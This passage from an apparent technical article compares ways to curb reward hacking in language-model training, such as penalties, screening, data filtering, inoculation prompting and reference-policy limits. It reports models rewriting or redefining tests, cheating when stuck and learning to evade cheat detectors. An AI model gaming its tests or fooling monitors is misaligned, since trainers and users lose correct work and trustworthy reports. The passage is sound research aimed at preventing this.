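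Some of the fall could come from how Khalifa and colleagues measured cheating. They counted only solutions that passed the visible tests, so a model that solved more problems honestly would have a lower cheating share even if it cheated just as often. But this would explain the whole drop on HumanEval only if the number of honest passing solutions had risen about three and a half times. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was also only moderate to substantial.

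The transfer experiment with penalties used one 7-billion-parameter model, two collections of short programming problems and exact detection of cheating during training. It doesn't show whether a penalty on coding would reduce cheating in office work or research, or whether the effect would last if honest answers were sometimes penalised by mistake. Larger models may be better at telling tasks with a penalty from tasks without one, which would weaken the carry-over, or they may generalise more broadly, which would strengthen it. Khalifa and colleagues also note that their puzzle captures only overt cheating within a single answer. None of the three penalties was large enough to deter an agent from cheating as a last resort when it was stuck, and an agent has many more chances to get stuck on a long task.

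## Alternatives to a penalty

A penalty acts on the left-hand side of the condition

(d − e)P > (1 − q)(R − f).

Trainers can also reduce cheating without raising the penalty. Some methods change another term in the condition for deterring cheating, and others leave that condition unchanged but change how often the agent tries to cheat.

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Withholding the reward | Sets P equal to R for a caught cheat |
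| Closing the loophole | Lowers the reward from cheating to f |
| Screening | Drops flagged attempts from the update, so P plays no part |
| Easier tasks or a more skilled starting model | Raises q |
| Filtering earlier training data, or forbidding cheating in the prompt | Makes the agent try cheating less often |
| Inoculation prompting | Limits how far the habit carries over to ordinary prompts |
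| Staying close to a reference policy | Adds a charge for behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows |

### Withholding the reward and closing the loophole

A trainer can simply give flagged attempts no reward. For a caught cheat, this is the same as a penalty equal to R. With f at 0, it differs from that penalty only for honest failures that the detector wrongly flags. The penalty reduces their reward to −R, while withholding leaves it at 0. Cheating then earns (1 − d)R on average and honest work earns (1 − e)qR, so honest work earns more when

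q > (1 − d) ÷ (1 − e).

If the trainer withholds the reward from flagged attempts, the success rate at which honest work earns more than cheating doesn't depend on the size of the reward. With a detector that flags 80% of cheats and 5% of honest attempts, the honest success rate must be above 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a penalty equal to the reward. Withholding also never makes honest work worth less than a trivial answer that earns 0. But unlike a penalty, it can't be increased when it is too weak. If the agent's honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, cheating earns an average of 20% of the reward and honest work about 5%.

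Khalifa and colleagues argue that a penalty of 1 in Countdown-Code, which withholds the whole reward, is more demanding to apply than their smaller penalties. They say it amounts to rewarding true correctness, which requires an exact check of every answer, whereas a smaller penalty requires only a comparison of the files before and after. This distinction is doubtful in their own task, because the comparison finds the same cheats whatever the size of the penalty and so would work equally well with a penalty of 1.

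Closing the loophole has the same effect on a cheat as detecting it every time and withholding the reward. In the time-zone task, the grader could run its own copy of the twelve tests. An agent that rewrote the copy in its folder and left the function broken would then earn only f, and training would discourage the cheat as long as honest work sometimes succeeded. Such loopholes are easy to create by accident. *Steering RL Training* points out that if a developer defines the tests in code that runs before the model's program, the program can redefine them.

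A trainer can close only the loopholes they know about, and others may remain. In the HACKTRACE experiments, for example, the model cheated even though the test file was locked.

### Screening

Screening leaves flagged attempts out of the training update. In the version Wong and colleagues used, a flagged attempt doesn't count towards its group's mean or standard deviation, and its reward has no effect on the policy.

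If the detector misses one of the three cheats in the earlier group of eight attempts, which also had two honest successes and three honest failures, screening removes only the other two cheats. Of the six attempts left, three earned 1 and three earned 0, so the missed cheat has an advantage of +1, the same as an honest success, and screening encourages cheating. With a penalty of 1 instead, the missed cheat has an advantage of +1.29 and each caught cheat has −0.77. These three advantages add up to −0.26, so the penalty discourages cheating overall.

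Screening out detected cheats slows the spread of cheating but can't reverse it if the detector misses some. Each missed cheat stays in the update with the full reward, which is above average whenever some honest attempts fail. Even a perfect detector only removes the direct encouragement to cheat, because a caught cheat has no effect on the update.

*Steering RL Training* compared screening with the penalty of 3.0, using the same five detectors and three runs per detector for each method. With the exact detector, screening left 0.9% cheating after training, against about 0% for the penalty. Across all detectors, cheating exceeded 20% in four of the fifteen screening runs and one of the fifteen penalty runs. Two of the four screening runs used the language-model judge and one used the probe. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the methods were equally reliable, at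 least four of the five such runs would be screening runs about 16% of the time.

Screening harmed coding ability less than a penalty did. At the same detector accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). When the detector wrongly flags an honest attempt, screening wastes that attempt, while a penalty also discourages the model from repeating what it did there.

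In Wong and colleagues' longer runs of 2026, cheating broke out in four of ten runs even though exact screening removed every attempt they counted as cheating. This happened because they counted an attempt only if it replaced the test function and its solution failed the original tests. A model that replaced the function and also solved the problem kept its full reward. Suppose a model replaces the tests in ten attempts that all pass its own version, and two of the solutions are correct. Screening removes the other eight, so replacing the tests appears to succeed every time. A penalty equal to the reward would keep all ten in the update, with an average reward of only 0.2 (taking R as 1 and f as 0). Screened models learned to replace the tests habitually, which led to cheating. A trainer could avoid this by flagging every replaced test function, whether or not the solution is correct.

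Screening can also remove too much. In one run from *Steering RL Training*, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and the judge was less accurate on long answers. The judge began flagging nearly every attempt, and almost all of the few left in the update were cheats it had missed. Because so few were left, each had a large influence, and cheating became dominant within a few updates.

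### Easier tasks

Easier tasks raise the honest success rate, which shrinks the extra gain from cheating. Wong and colleagues replaced some of their programming problems with easier ones, which raised the model's starting success rate from 20% to 49%. Cheating then took over in fewer runs and, on average, about 70 updates later. Models trained on the easier set also solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems than models trained on the original set.

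Raising the honest success rate q weakens the push towards cheating, but can't remove the gain from cheating by itself, since (1 − q)(R − f) stays above zero until honest work always succeeds. In a group of sixteen attempts on a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, a lone undetected cheat typically appears beside three honest successes and has an advantage of 1.73. At a success rate of 49%, it appears beside about seven, and its advantage falls to 1. A higher q also gives the agent more practice at honest work before cheating becomes a habit.

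Leaving out the hardest problems does little to deter an agent that cheats only when stuck, because q doesn't affect what that agent gains by cheating. It also removes some of what the developers wanted the agent to learn. Starting with a more skilled model would raise q without that loss.

### Filtering the data used before reward training

An agent can't be rewarded for a cheat that it never tries. In Countdown-Code, the Qwen model learned to cheat by imitating a few cheating solutions, which the researchers had kept because they passed the check. Filtering out those solutions prevented the cheating and gave an honest success rate of about 78%, the highest of any method they tried, including the penalties. Filtering requires an exact check of correctness, but only once and on a fixed collection of answers.

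Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in sets of 2,000 solutions. In all three small models they tested, cheating took hold sooner when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only the speed, and cheating reached about 80% in every case. For Qwen2.5-3B, cheating levelled off at about 19% when the share was 5%, and at 45% to 52% when it was higher.

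Filtering leaves the reward for cheating in place, so an agent that discovers a cheat on its own will still learn it. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reward without an imitation stage, and two learned to cheat. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which changed the target number in about 60% of its answers. The model in Wong and colleagues' experiments also learned to cheat, though it almost never did so at the start.

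### Forbidding and permitting cheating in the prompt

Instructions can also make cheating rarer without changing any reward. Khalifa and colleagues tried a mild prompt, which told the model not to modify the test file or the checking function, and a stricter one, which added that any attempt to get around the checks would invalidate the solution. Both reduced cheating to below 20%, and faster than the penalties did. But honest success fell to zero under the stricter prompt and settled near 40% under the milder one, while it kept rising under the penalties. The condition does not explain this loss, since the prompts left every reward unchanged.

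In inoculation prompting, the trainer tells the model during training that it may cheat, then removes the permission before use. The trainer hopes the model will learn to cheat only when invited. Khalifa and colleagues told two Qwen models that they could override the checking function. The models cheated in nearly 100% of attempts during training and almost never once the permission was removed. Their rate of honest success fell early in training and only partly recovered, as one would expect when models spend their attempts cheating.

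Inoculation was much less reliable in *Steering RL Training*. Some runs ended with little cheating on ordinary prompts, while in others the model learned to cheat almost completely. The prompt that protected best told the model to pass the tests and explicitly described the loophole, but it also harmed coding ability the most. Even when inoculation succeeds, the trained model still cheats if a prompt gives it permission to, and a user might give similar permission by accident.

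### Staying close to a reference policy

A trainer can limit how far the agent moves from behaviour the trainer already trusts, instead of looking for cheating. The earlier section on training algorithms described one such limit, the KL penalty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose another and prove a guarantee for it.

The work starts from the idea that a reward usually works well for the behaviour its designers had in mind. In a talk about the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) describes the reference policy as representing that behaviour, or the data from which the reward was learned. In one of the paper's examples, self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of traffic. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. But the trained cars blocked a motorway on-ramp, which let traffic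 on the motorway move faster while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

Let r be the correlation between the measured reward and the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour, and σ the standard deviation of the measured reward there. The method maximises

measured reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ².

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For a single choice, where the new policy takes action a with probability π(a) and the reference policy with probability π₀(a),

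χ² = Σ π(a)² ÷ π₀(a) − 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a policy scores higher on this objective than the reference policy, its true reward is higher too. The proof requires that the new policy never do anything the reference policy never does.

To apply the formula to cheating, suppose the reference policy solves a task honestly 40% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and fails the other 59%. The grader gives a reward of 1 for passing, and the developers value only honest success. Then r is 0.98 and the multiplier σ√(1 − r²) is 0.099.

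| Policy | Measured reward | Charge | Measured reward minus charge | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Always cheats | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Always succeeds honestly | 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |

The charge is far larger for cheating than for honest success because the reference policy rarely cheats. If the honest success rate stays fixed, each additional percentage point of cheating brings a gain of 0.006 and a charge of 0.01. The charge therefore works like a penalty about equal to R, the figure from the rule of thumb, but needs no detector.

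This method has limits that a penalty doesn't. The objective treats cheats and honest successes differently only according to how common each was in the reference policy. If the agent could learn to pass every time, the best-scoring policy would keep the reference policy's ratio of one cheat to forty honest successes, so cheating would rise from 1% to 2.4%. Calculating r also requires knowing the true reward for at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

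On long tasks, it matters whether the penalty for diverging from a reference policy covers only the agent's individual actions or also the situations it reaches. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure divergence over both situations and actions. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two measures are the same.

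The table gives the true reward in their five tests, where higher is better and each task has its own scale.

| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL penalty on actions | χ² charge on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
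| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes (small grid) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a limit was disastrous in every task, and the χ² penalty prevented this each time. But the results for each method use the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a trainer normally can't measure. Staying close to the reference policy also gave up most of the possible improvement in the pandemic task, where a policy trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65.

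Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the guarantee is weak in the worst case. Many true rewards could have the same correlation with the measured reward, so they train the policy against whichever of these would give it the lowest score. Their objective has nearly the same form, with a somewhat different penalty term, and they report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. Neither group tested an agent that could rewrite its own tests.

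### For and against penalising

The main argument for a penalty is that each caught cheat trains the agent against cheating. Screening ignores caught cheats, and filtering doesn't correct a habit that has already formed. This explains why the penalty did better than screening with an exact detector, and why related behaviour, such as needlessly replacing the test function, didn't grow in the same way. In Countdown-Code, larger penalties also reduced cheating on programming problems where no penalty applied.

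Critics of penalties reply that they discourage being flagged rather than cheating. When Wong and colleagues penalised cheats flagged by a language-model judge, the share of remaining cheats with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. The judge missed cheats with these features slightly more often. When the detector was a probe, screening prevented the drift in the model's internal activity that penalties had caused. A penalty may therefore leave the trainer with a model that still cheats and a detector that no longer works.

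A penalty and screening have different effects on the earlier group of eight cheats, of which the detector misses two. With a penalty, the update reinforces whatever helped those two escape detection. Screening removes the other six, and the remaining two have equal rewards, so they don't affect the update.

But screening doesn't remove the incentive to escape detection. In a group that also contains honest failures, training still reinforces missed cheats but not caught ones. Wong and colleagues found that models screened by a probe still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start, and that screening had no advantage over penalties when the detector was a judge. The HACKTRACE experiments also showed that some detectors stayed accurate under heavy penalties.

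Wong and colleagues recommend screening with probes, combined with a sensitive threshold and easier problems. In their medical task, this combination reduced flattery by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. In the biography task, it reduced invented facts by only 9 points, and screening did slightly worse than a penalty would have.

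The objection to penalties is weak when detection is exact, as when a check compares files that the agent has no reason to change. The agent can't make an altered file look unaltered, so a penalty can only teach it to leave the file alone or find a different loophole. Khalifa and colleagues advise filtering earlier data where a one-time check is feasible and penalising cheating during training otherwise. A trainer could also do both, since filtering makes cheating rare at the start and a penalty removes the incentive to cheat if the agent discovers how to later.
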